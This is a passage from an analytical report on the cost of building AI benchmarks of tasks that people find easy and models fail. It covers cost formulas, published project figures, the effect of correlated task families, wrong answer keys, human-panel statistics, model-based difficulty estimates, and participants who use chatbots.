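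ProbeLLM's grouping could reduce the human work needed to estimate that share. At the rate assumed earlier for AutoBencher, people would need about 21 hours to test all of DeepSeek V3.2's roughly 209 failures, but only three hours to test three typical questions from each of the ten groups. The smaller test would show which groups are worth exploring further, although it would miss the half of the failures that belong to no group. An isolated failure, such as GPT-4o's mistake in simple arithmetic, may be what the search was meant to find.

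## How automation changes the cost of finding a task

In ProbeLLM, finding a question that models fail cost well under a dollar, but nobody knows how many of the questions it found are easy for people. Comparing such a search with writing questions by hand requires adding up the cost of every step, including checking that people find the questions easy.

### The cost of one accepted task

Suppose a project makes N candidate tasks. Each costs g to write and s to run on models. If the models fail a share q of the candidates, qN tasks go on to the human check, which costs h for each task. If a share r of those survives, the project ends with rqN accepted tasks. It has spent N(g + s) on writing and screening and qNh on people. Dividing the total by the number of accepted tasks gives

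cost of one accepted task = [(g + s)/q + h]/r.

Finding one failure costs (g + s)/q, and checking it on people costs h. Dividing by r adds the cost of the failures that don't pass the check.

The prices in this example are assumptions. A person writes a question for $20, and a generator writes one for $0.05. Let s be $0.20, or one cent for each of twenty attempts by models. Let h be $2, which pays four people $20 an hour for 1.5 minutes each. Let r be 0.43, the share of complete families that survived the human check and the audit in Humanity's First Exam. If models fail half of the candidates, a hand-written task costs [(20 + 0.20)/0.5 + 2]/0.43, or about $99.

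| Share that models fail (q) | Hand-written task | Generated task | Human check's share of the generated task's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $99 | $6 | 80% |
| 10% | $474 | $10 | 44% |
| 1% | $4,700 | $63 | 7% |
| 0.1% | $47,000 | $586 | 1% |

Automation cuts the cost of finding a task by a factor of 17 when q is 50% and by a factor of 75 when q is 1%. But no generator can bring the cost below h/r, which is $4.65 here. When q is 50%, making writing and screening free would save only another $1.16 per task.

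When failures are rare, the human check adds little to the total, and both costs rise in proportion to 1/q. If q falls from 1% to 0.1%, a task becomes roughly ten times more expensive in either column. For generated tasks, finding a failure costs as much as checking it when q is 12.5%. Below that, most of the money goes to running models, mainly for screening, which costs four times as much per candidate as generation.

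The example keeps r fixed, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose that 1% of candidates are sound tasks that models fail and another 2% have wrong answer keys. Then q appears to be 3%, but two-thirds of the apparent failures come from faulty tasks, so r drops from 0.43 to about 0.14. The floor set by the human check triples to about $14, and a generated task costs $72 instead of $63. The floor rises as real failures become rarer, unless the answer keys are correct by construction.

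### What projects have paid

Published figures cover different steps, so they are not directly comparable:

| Project | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Players' base pay for each finished game | about $440 |
| AI GameStore | Making one game | about 30 minutes |
| AI GameStore | Players' time for each game | about 21 minutes |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | One puzzle attempted by GPT-5.2 | about $23 |
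| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | One puzzle attempted by Gemini 3 Flash | about 1 cent |
| ProbeLLM | Writing, answering and marking one question | under 10 cents |

ARC Prize paid 458 people about $130 each to test games, or roughly $59,500 in all, which is $440 for each of the 135 finished games. (Its technical report gives $115 a session, which would lower the cost per finished game to $390.) The $440 includes the cost of testing rejected games, and the average across all 414 candidates was about $144.

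The players' base pay doesn't include the cost of designing the games. If each of the eleven developers had cost $100,000 for one year of work, design would have cost about $8,100 per game, roughly 18 times the payments to players.

The $440 also depends on the lenient threshold of two winners per game. ARC Prize (2025) likewise reported at least two solvers for every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. If only one in 25 finished games met the stricter rule that three in four people win, the same share as among the public games, the base pay per accepted game would be about $11,000.

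AI GameStore's games were much cheaper. Ying and colleagues needed about half an hour to make each game, including about nine minutes of a person's feedback. Their 106 participants then played for about 35 hours in total, or 21 minutes per game, so testing a game took more human time than making it. At $20 an hour, half an hour of work costs $10 and 21 minutes of play costs $7. Models made almost no progress in about 35% of the games. If only those games had gone to players, each would have cost about $36 (10/0.35 + 7), excluding the cost of the models. That figure assumes r is 1, and nobody has measured how many of the games are easy for people.

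Screening can cost more than everything else. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run on the subset of 135 CAPTCHAs, while Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 for $6.50. GPT-5.2 therefore cost more than 1,800 times as much per attempt, for a score 2.7 points higher. In the worked example, a generated task screened at $23 an attempt would cost about $112 even with a q of 50%, more than the hand-written task with cheap screening.

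ProbeLLM shows that a human check can cost much more than the automated search when failures are common. Huang and colleagues spent between about 5 and 10 cents per question, depending on the starting test and the type of search. DeepSeek V3.2 failed about 209 of its 500 questions, so each failure cost at most 24 cents to find. A human check at $2 would have cost at least eight times as much.

### Raising the failure rate by searching

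A project can also lower its costs by looking where failures are more common, which raises q. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. In each round, one model uses earlier results to choose which kinds of reasoning to test next, such as recalling who said something or ordering events, and another model writes the questions. An evaluator then scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure.

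The researchers compared this search with random choice on five transcripts, with up to 200 questions for each. The guided search found failures with 7.1% of its questions, against 2.9% for random choice, and used 2.14 million tokens per failure instead of 5.27 million. Both methods therefore used about 150,000 tokens per question, so nearly all of the reduction in tokens per failure came from the higher failure rate. Both methods found equally few failures in the first round, but by the fifteenth the guided search was finding 3.5 times as many.

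If a guided search raised q from 1% to 2.5% in the worked example and r stayed the same, the cost of a generated task would fall from $63 to $28. If the search finds more failures by moving to questions that people also find hard, r falls and the saving shrinks. The saving disappears if r falls by the same factor as q rises.

A common way to save money is to screen tasks on a cheap model first and give an expensive model only the ones that the cheap model fails. In this project, screening on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini would have discarded nearly half of the questions that the stronger GPT-5.2-chat failed, because the weaker models each failed only 51% to 54% of them.

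### Ten thousand instances of one family

A script can generate more instances of a task with almost no extra effort, but this does not make weaknesses easy to find, because a model may fail ten thousand instances for a single reason. For example, a single hint let Gemini 3 Flash solve all twenty Red Dot CAPTCHA puzzles, and the same hint would have worked just as well on ten thousand.

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a model's result on one instance reveals nothing about its results on the others, and 1 if the model always passes or fails the whole family. For estimating how often a model fails in general, m instances of one family are worth

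m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tasks. If ρ is 1, the answer is one task, however large m is. But a weak correlation is enough to make most instances redundant. Kelly and colleagues found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models on Humanity's First Exam. With those values, ten thousand instances of one family would be worth only 5 to 11 independent tasks. A script that changes only the numbers would probably have a higher correlation, and its instances would be worth even less.

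The same low values mean that the four questions in a hand-written family count as between 2.5 and 3.1 independent tasks, so a family does not simply represent one weakness. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. Families are still the better unit for a generator, but their number is only a rough count of weaknesses.

The cost comparison changes when we count families instead of instances. Liu and colleagues screened each family by running Gemini 3 Flash on 20 puzzles, which would cost about 25 cents at the rate of their main test. The ten human attempts took a total of about five minutes. But somebody also had to invent the family, build the web page and write the generator. If that takes $500 of a programmer's time, the family costs at least $500, even if each instance is free. So with scripts alone, finding a new weakness still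 costs close to the amount in the hand-written column. Language models can lower that cost because they can also propose families. Lu, Hu and Clune's automated search cost about 34 cents for each family it kept, although GPT-4o could do most of those tasks.

A high failure count may also exaggerate what a test has found. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual tasks, five from each of 17 families. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved only nine tasks and scored zero on 11 families. Five tasks per family are too few to show that GPT-5.5 always fails on those 11, because nine right answers scattered at random over the 85 tasks would leave about ten families with none. Several of the families also involve counting, such as counting regions or tangled loops, so the failures on them may share a cause. The results do show that q can still be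 about 90% in well-chosen visual families.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compares ways to allocate a limited testing budget and cautions that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

### Training on the generator

A published generator can also serve as training material, as those in Reasoning Gym do. If training lowers q for one family from 50% to 1%, the cost of a new task from that family rises from $6 to $63 in the worked example. Running the generator costs the same as before, but nearly everything it produces is now too easy for the model.

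Developers may not need many examples. In the training experiment with ProbeLLM's questions, 150 to 200 examples worked best, far fewer than a generator can produce.

In Adversarial NLI, people wrote sentences in successive rounds to fool language models. Nie and colleagues found that adding the second round's sentences to the training data raised a model's accuracy on that round's test from 19.3% to 44.3%. Accuracy on the third round's test did not improve (22.0% before, 20.4% after), partly by design, because people had written the third round against models with this extra training.

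*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) uses numerical reasoning to illustrate the process. If the first model is weak at it, writers will produce many sentences with numbers. The next model trains on those sentences and should improve, so numbers fool it less often and the writers must try something else. Human writers can make that change unprompted, whereas a script keeps producing the same kind of task until somebody rewrites it.

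Keeping the generator private slows this down, but ordinary progress also shortens the time a test stays useful. If each of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam had cost $99, the total would come to about $4,500 for each of the dozen or so questions that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solves. Kelly and colleagues recommend refreshing such tests continually, which would make this a recurring cost.

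### Whether a rising cost means that unevenness is disappearing

A rising cost shows that AI is becoming less uneven only if the cost tracks how rare failures are. Automation can lower the cost even as failures become rarer. Suppose, in the worked example, that people write the questions at first and models fail half of them. Later, a generator writes the questions and models fail 1%. The cost of an accepted task has fallen from $99 to $63, although failures are fifty times rarer. Someone who looked only at the cost would conclude that weak spots had become slightly easier to find.

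Costs can also rise when models have not changed, for example if a project raises its pay, screens tasks with a more expensive model or adopts a stricter human check. Time is also an unreliable substitute for money. In Adversarial NLI, the average time per success on Wikipedia passages fell from 355 seconds in the second round to 337 in the third, even though a smaller share of sentences fooled the model (6.9%, down from 8.1%).

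A better measure is the number of candidates needed per accepted task, 1/(qr). It excludes prices, so it doesn't fall just because writing or screening becomes cheaper. But it can fall because the search has improved, so it is comparable over time only if the search method stays the same.

A rise in this number would apply only to the kinds of task that the search can propose. A generator of short text puzzles might find almost nothing while the best model still failed about 90% of the tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*. If developers had trained the model on the generator's tasks, it would rarely fail them, whether or not it had improved elsewhere. A rise is therefore the strongest evidence of improvement when the search covers many kinds of task, including pictures, and its generator is private.

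### The same search on successive models

A project could test the inference by repeating one search each time a new model comes out:

1. Fix the generator, its instructions and the number of candidates, and keep all of them private.
2. Start a fresh search for each model, with the same harness, so that the search can find that model's own weak spots.
3. Give the failures to new participants who have not seen the tasks, with the same threshold for ease.
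4. Report q, r and the number of different families among the accepted tasks.

Testing a random sample of candidates would also help, since a guided search may be better at finding one model's failures than another's.

The number of candidates has to be fairly large. If the share of candidates accepted falls from 1% to 0.5%, a project with 5,000 candidates per model would expect about 50 accepted tasks for the older model and 25 for the newer one, a difference unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 candidates, it would expect 10 and 5, a difference that could easily be chance. At the prices in the worked example, 5,000 candidates would cost about $1,500 per model, including the human check. The project would need more candidates if the failures came from only a few families.

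No published project appears to have done all of this for tasks that humans find easy. Khairy and colleagues came close when they ran the same search, with the same budget, on three models and 20 transcripts. The failure rate was 10.1% for GPT-4.1, 5.2% for the newer GPT-5.2-chat, and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, which is smaller than GPT-4.1 but not older. Finding one failure therefore took about 19 questions with GPT-5.2-chat, compared with about 10 with GPT-4.1.

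Serious failures, meaning answers with a score of 2 or lower, declined less than failures overall. They made up 19% of GPT-4.1's failures and 27% of GPT-5.2-chat's, so they fell only from about 1.9% to 1.4% of all questions. An evaluator based on GPT-5.2 gave these scores. The researchers calibrated it against Claude's judgements, but it might still score a model from its own family too high.

The same experiment shows why each model needs a fresh search. GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that the two weaker models had failed, but a new search found failures at about half of GPT-4.1's rate. Luck may explain part of the difference, since a model does not always repeat its own mistakes. The newer model also had failures that the older ones did not share, which a fixed list of old questions would have missed.

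ProbeLLM's results for successive GPT models also suggest that failures cost more to find in newer models. At 10 cents a question, finding a failure would have cost about 13 cents with GPT-3.5 and 34 cents with GPT-5.2, because the error rate fell. The number of failure groups fell too, which would roughly triple the cost of finding each group if the budgets were equal.

Both projects therefore found failures becoming rarer, at least in the kinds of question they searched. Neither had people attempt the questions, so they measured changes in q but not in r. ProbeLLM's later failures were increasingly specialised, so failures on questions that people find easy may have declined faster than its error rates did.

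## Whether generated tasks must be tested on people

Testing on people can be the most expensive step in making a task when models fail many of the candidates, so designers have a reason to skip it. Three arguments for skipping it are each partly true, but none shows how many people can solve the tasks left after model screening. The first is that a script that builds each task from its answer cannot record a wrong answer. The second is that a task like counting mugs is obviously easy, and the third is that a language model can estimate how hard people would find a task.

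### Wrong answer keys among the failures

Let e be the share of candidates with a wrong answer key, and f the share of sound candidates that the model fails. Since screening keeps practically every task with a wrong key, the share of apparent failures that come from wrong keys is

e/[e + (1 − e)f].

If 2% of the keys are wrong, the result depends on how good the model is:

| Sound tasks that the model fails | Apparent failures caused by wrong keys |
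|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 80% |

Requiring a model to fail the same task repeatedly increases the share of selected tasks that have wrong answer keys. If a model fails every sound task 2% of the time at random, it will fail only 0.04% of sound tasks twice in two attempts. It will fail nearly all the tasks with wrong keys both times, so they would make up about 98% of the tasks that remain. Real failures cluster on particular tasks, which weakens the effect, but a task that every model always fails is still worth rechecking.

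Building tasks from their answers solves this problem but leaves others. The fruit puzzles of Malek and colleagues had correct answer keys under the script's rules, but some of their sentences were ambiguous. Screening for tasks that models fail also keeps tasks that are hard for people. Suppose that 5% of candidates are hard for people, and that models fail half of these but only 1% of the easy ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, models would fail 25 hard tasks and about 10 easy ones. More than 70% of the tasks that models fail would then be hard for people, even if every answer key were correct.

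Testing a generated task on people can reveal faults in the answer key or in the task itself. If most participants agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If their answers are scattered, the task is probably unclear or too hard.

### Questions that defeat people too

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives an example of this overlap. Each of 120 online participants answered 40 questions from a set of 160. Each question gave the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

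People answered 78.8% of the questions correctly. They scored 84.6% on questions that at least six of the eight models got right, but 48.7%, about what they would get by guessing, on questions that at least six got wrong. Keeping only the questions that most models fail would therefore leave a set that people also do badly on, even though these are everyday questions that require no special knowledge.

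The 48.7% is an average, so it could come from questions that baffled people or from a mix of sound questions and ones with wrong answer keys. The overlap may also be unusually strong here. The makers of the original collection used BERT to pick the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart, and the same kind of filtering made some of HellaSwag's questions hard for people. The eight models were mostly open models from 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, so the result may differ for the leading models of late 2026.

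*CREATE* (2026) found a weaker overlap on visual word-association puzzles, 80 of which people tried. At least one participant solved 30 of the 39 puzzles (77%) that some model had solved, and 26 of the 41 (63%) that all eleven models had missed. Keeping only the puzzles that every model missed would therefore have made the set somewhat harder for people, but it would still have included many that at least one person could solve.

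### How the order can also reverse

In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models. Both patterns can hold at once, because this one appears across kinds of task and the other among tasks of the same kind.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, found both in the same data. They gave 100 puzzles from five families to online participants and three models. Both groups could solve the puzzles reliably, so the researchers measured difficulty by effort, using response time for people and reasoning token count for models.

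Within a puzzle family, the puzzles that took people longer also took models more tokens, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24, were the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for models but easier than average for people.

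This suggests choosing task families in which people have the advantage, and being wary of keeping only the instances in a family that models fail. Those instances are likely to be the longest mazes or the most crowded pictures, which are harder for people too.

The results of Humanity's First Exam do not fully fit this explanation. Even among its vision questions, models did slightly worse on the seeds that all four people solved (81%) than on those that three solved (88%). But Kelly and colleagues had already removed the seeds on which people did badly, and the difference between three and four correct answers is a poor measure of difficulty. The effort people need for puzzles that everyone can solve may also follow a different pattern from failure.

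### Starting from what people find easy

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 models on the same 960 picture questions, 96 from each of ten existing tests. They reduced each question to two possible answers. One hundred people took part online and 20 in a laboratory, each answering 240 questions. The picture stayed on screen for either 80 milliseconds or as long as the participant wanted, and the question appeared either before or after the picture. Another 33 people answered some of the questions with the original answer options.

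People did best, scoring 81.0%, when they read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked. They scored 66.9% when they saw the picture briefly and the question afterwards. In the best condition, at least 85% of participants answered each of 518 questions correctly. Each question had only four to nine online answers, so this usually means that every participant got it right. All eleven of the stronger models solved 261 of these questions, and only two questions were missed by nine or more of the models.

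Two out of 518 is a yield of about 0.4%. The opposite was more common, with all eleven models solving 18 questions that at most half of the people got right. This suggests that taking questions people find easy from existing tests is an inefficient way to find failures that AI models share.

However, the two-answer format hides some failures. If all eleven models guessed independently at random, nine or more would miss a given question only about 3% of the time. So even if only two questions were missed by that many models, the models could have been guessing on several dozen.

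Exam questions that people find easy and AI systems fail are also scarce. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the easiest third of questions in four exams, based on real test-takers' results. Most of the 21 models failed between 0% and 1.3% of them, depending on the exam. The highest figure, 1.3% for school mathematics, is about six questions.

Finding tasks that people do easily and AI fails usually means looking at less familiar kinds of task, where existing exam results are little help in predicting how well people will do.

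### When a task only looks easy

Judgements of ease, already unreliable in Humanity's First Exam, can also mislead because the designer and the participant may not see the same thing.

One of HumanVQA's ten sources, V*, contains questions about small details in large pictures. The published human score on V* is 98.95%, but HumanVQA's participants scored 60.6% in the best condition, when guessing would have given 50%. They saw pictures no more than 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see. The comparison is approximate because HumanVQA used only 96 of the V* questions and changed the answer format. Human scores were also lower than published on two other tests, by 13 points on MMVP and two on Winoground.

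A generator that draws pictures can easily have the same problem, because steam that is obvious on the programmer's monitor may be invisible on a phone.

Many tests provide little evidence of whether people find them easy. Kang and colleagues audited reports on 101 tests of image understanding and found that 52 gave no human score. Another 28 gave a score without the number of participants, and only one report stated a time limit for participants. For text, Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 trick and common-sense questions. Its human score of 83.7% comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. That score is reasonable evidence that people can do the test as a whole, but it hardly shows which questions are easy.

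### Asking models how hard a task is for people

Exam boards would also like to avoid human testing, because trying out new questions on students can take months. Several recent studies have therefore compared models' estimates of difficulty with students' results.

Li, Chen and colleagues asked 21 models to rate questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading exam and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They gave the models the correct answers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) had models sort 1,443 reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of US schools.

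| Study | Method | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Direct rating, average of 21 models | 0.28 |
| | Direct rating by GPT-5 | 0.34 |
| | Direct rating by GPT-4.1, the best model | 0.44 |
| Wang, Jiao and colleagues | Direct rating by GPT-5.4 | 0.40 |
| | Direct rating by GPT-4.1, best setting | 0.60 |
| | Small model trained on rated questions | 0.63 |
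| Acquaye and colleagues | Direct estimate of the share of students who succeed | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| | Simulated classrooms, best results | 0.75 to 0.82 |

With a correlation of 0.44, the model's ratings are only a little better than random choice for picking easy tasks. If the ratings and the true difficulties follow a bell curve, and a designer keeps the half of the tasks that the model rates easiest, about 65% of those tasks will belong to the easier half, compared with 50% for a random choice.

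More capable models do not seem to be better at judging what people find easy. The newer models in these studies rated nearly everything as easy, perhaps because it was easy for them. The percentages that Wang, Jiao and colleagues published for their 217 test questions imply that GPT-5.4 labelled 180 as easy, of which 74 (41%) were. Since 35% of all the questions were easy, the label carried almost no information. The older GPT-4.1 labelled only 50 questions as easy, of which 42 were, but it missed 35 other easy ones.

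The simulated classrooms did much better. Acquaye and colleagues told a model to answer each question as a student with a given name and one of four skill levels, repeated this for a whole class, and counted the correct answers. Gemma models, which were weaker at mathematics, predicted students' results better than stronger Llama and Qwen models, apparently because the stronger ones had trouble making realistic mistakes.

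But this method is least suitable for tasks that people find easy and models fail, because it predicts that a question is hard for people when the model, playing a student, gets it wrong. If a model cannot count the mugs, its simulated students cannot either, and the method will label the task hard. Simulated students can predict human difficulty only where models and people fail on the same things.

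Asking a model to play a role doesn't reliably change what it can do. In the exams studied by Li, Chen and colleagues, telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty ratings over several such roles raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what people would answer in each viewing condition. The models' accuracy varied by at most three points between conditions, compared with 14 for people, and the predictions came no closer to people's actual answers.

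*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which also simulates students of different abilities, concludes that such models are useful for low-stakes pre-testing but cannot yet replace human testing in formal exams. A designer could similarly use them to rank candidate tasks before testing the tasks on people. None of these studies tested the models on tasks chosen because models fail them, so the published correlations may be too optimistic for this purpose.

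### What a small panel can show

A human check can itself be too weak. Suppose that each participant independently has the same chance of solving a task. The table gives the probability that the task passes three different rules:

| People who can solve the task | At least 3 of 4 | At least 2 of 10 | At least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 26% | 0% |
| 30% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| 60% | 48% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
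| 80% | 82% | 100% | 21% |
| 90% | 95% | 100% | 68% |
| 95% | 99% | 100% | 92% |

Kelly and colleagues used the rule in the first column of results. It rejects most tasks that few people can solve but lets through nearly half of those that 60% can. Under the second rule, which is the one for the ARC-AGI-3 games, a game that only 30% of people can finish has an 85% chance of passing. The last rule is much stricter, and it also rejects about a third of the tasks that 90% of people can solve.

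The tasks that pass also look easier than they are. If 90% of people can solve each task in one half of a collection and 60% can solve each task in the other, a third of the tasks accepted by a "3 of 4" check would come from the harder half. The panel would average 89% on the accepted tasks, but new participants would average only 80%, because some tasks passed by luck. Testing the finished collection on new people would remove this bias.

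Showing that a single task is easy takes a large panel. At the usual 95% confidence level, if four out of four people solve a task, the share of all people who can solve it could still be as low as 47%. To show that at least 80% of people can solve it, 14 people in a row would have to succeed, and for 90% it would take 29. At the 50 cents per attempt assumed in the cost example, 29 attempts cost $14.50, compared with $2 for four.

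### Testing a sample from a generator

With a generator, people need to try only a sample of the instances. If 100 people each attempt one randomly chosen instance and 95 succeed, people's average success rate across all the generator's instances is probably between 89% and 98%. This test costs about $50 whether the generator produces a thousand instances or a million, because the precision depends on the sample size.

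The sample tested on people has to come from the tasks that the designer will use. Suppose a generator draws pictures of mugs, and people can solve all of them except the 5% in which the steam is too faint. A random sample taken before any screening will correctly give a human score of about 95%. The designer then keeps only the pictures that a model fails. If the model fails all the faint pictures and 5% of the clear ones, about half of the pictures kept are faint, and people can solve only 49% of the pictures kept.

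Screening whole families of tasks avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues kept or rejected each CAPTCHA family as a whole, so a random sample of a family's instances represented what a website would use.

People who can count four mugs may fail with 40, so each difficulty setting also needs its own sample. Each participant should try only one or two instances of a task family, because by the tenth maze they have had practice, and their results no longer show whether people succeed at the first try.

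A good sample can miss rare faults. If people solve all 100 sampled instances, up to about 3% of the generator's output could still be faulty. That may be acceptable for a CAPTCHA, where a visitor can ask for another puzzle, but it is a serious problem if a search later selects the instances that models fail.

The method works less well when a language model writes a different kind of question each time. A random sample still shows what share of the questions are easy, but not which ones. Anyone who wants to publish a particular question as an example people find easy has to test that question on people.

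Models' estimates can make a human-tested sample of tasks more informative. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every item and people rate a random subset, then using the human ratings to correct the model's. The simplest correction subtracts the model's average error on the subset. Suppose a model predicts that people will have an average success rate of 90% on 10,000 tasks. On the 200 tasks that people try, it predicts 88%, but people score 74%. The model's prediction was 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 tasks is 76%.

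The correction removes the model's bias, but how much human testing it saves depends on how well the model's predictions track human results. At a correlation of 0.44, the predictions explain about a fifth of the variation between tasks (0.44² ≈ 0.19), so they could replace at most about a fifth of the human testing. The paper recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item that the model predicts badly.

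### Who takes part and under what conditions

How easy a task is depends on who does it and in what setting. The CAPTCHAs of Liu and colleagues were noticeably harder for people without a computer science background. Online panels reach a broader range of people but are still selective. HumanVQA's main online study accepted US residents who were fluent in English and used a computer, and Arthur's participants were native English speakers in the US with an average age of 33. Neither sample shows much about children or elderly people.

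Small changes in the task can matter as much as the choice of people. When Kang and colleagues restored the original set of up to five answer options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Viewing conditions also affected whether models outperformed people. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who only glimpsed the picture, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time.

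Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and letting people zoom in when details matter. By the same principle, if a model may run code, it seems fair to give people a calculator.

Instructions and pay affect how hard people try. Arthur asked participants to answer as quickly as they could while remaining accurate, and they took about nine minutes for 40 questions, so haste may explain some of their mistakes. HumanVQA paid $14 an hour regardless of the score, which gives people little reason to persist with a hard question. A bonus for each success, as in the ARC-AGI-3 study, can tempt people to abandon a hard question for an easier one.

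Researchers can remove careless participants, but they need to set the exclusion rule in advance. Excluding people merely because they got many answers wrong would make any task look easy. HumanVQA allowed at most two failures on eight attention checks. In the smaller study with the original options, the researchers excluded a participant whose median response time was a tenth of a second.

### Participants who use AI

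An online participant may also pass the question to a chatbot. To detect this, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs in a survey of 250 people in the summer of 2025. They estimated that fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific used AI for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for online work. They could not confirm individual cases. Earlier studies that they cite, which used other methods and tasks, put the share between 21% and 46%.

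Participants who copy a chatbot's answers can distort a human check in either direction. Suppose that 95% of people can solve a task and the chatbot always fails it. If 10% of participants copy its answer, the measured success rate drops to about 86%. If 80% do, the rate drops to 19%, and a check that requires three of four participants to succeed would pass the task only 2% of the time, even though it is the kind of task the check is meant to find.

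A task that is hard for people can look easy if participants copy answers from a chatbot. If only 30% of people can solve a task, but 80% of participants copy from a chatbot that is better than the screening model and always solves it, the apparent human score would rise to 86%.

Some countermeasures are simple. When Xu and Malkin asked a group of Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful because the answers got worse. They recommend recording keystrokes and including questions designed to detect AI. These methods work best for written answers, and a participant who photographs a picture puzzle with a phone would leave few traces. Supervised sessions, like those ARC Prize held for its games, make this much harder, but they cost more and reach only people who can travel to them.
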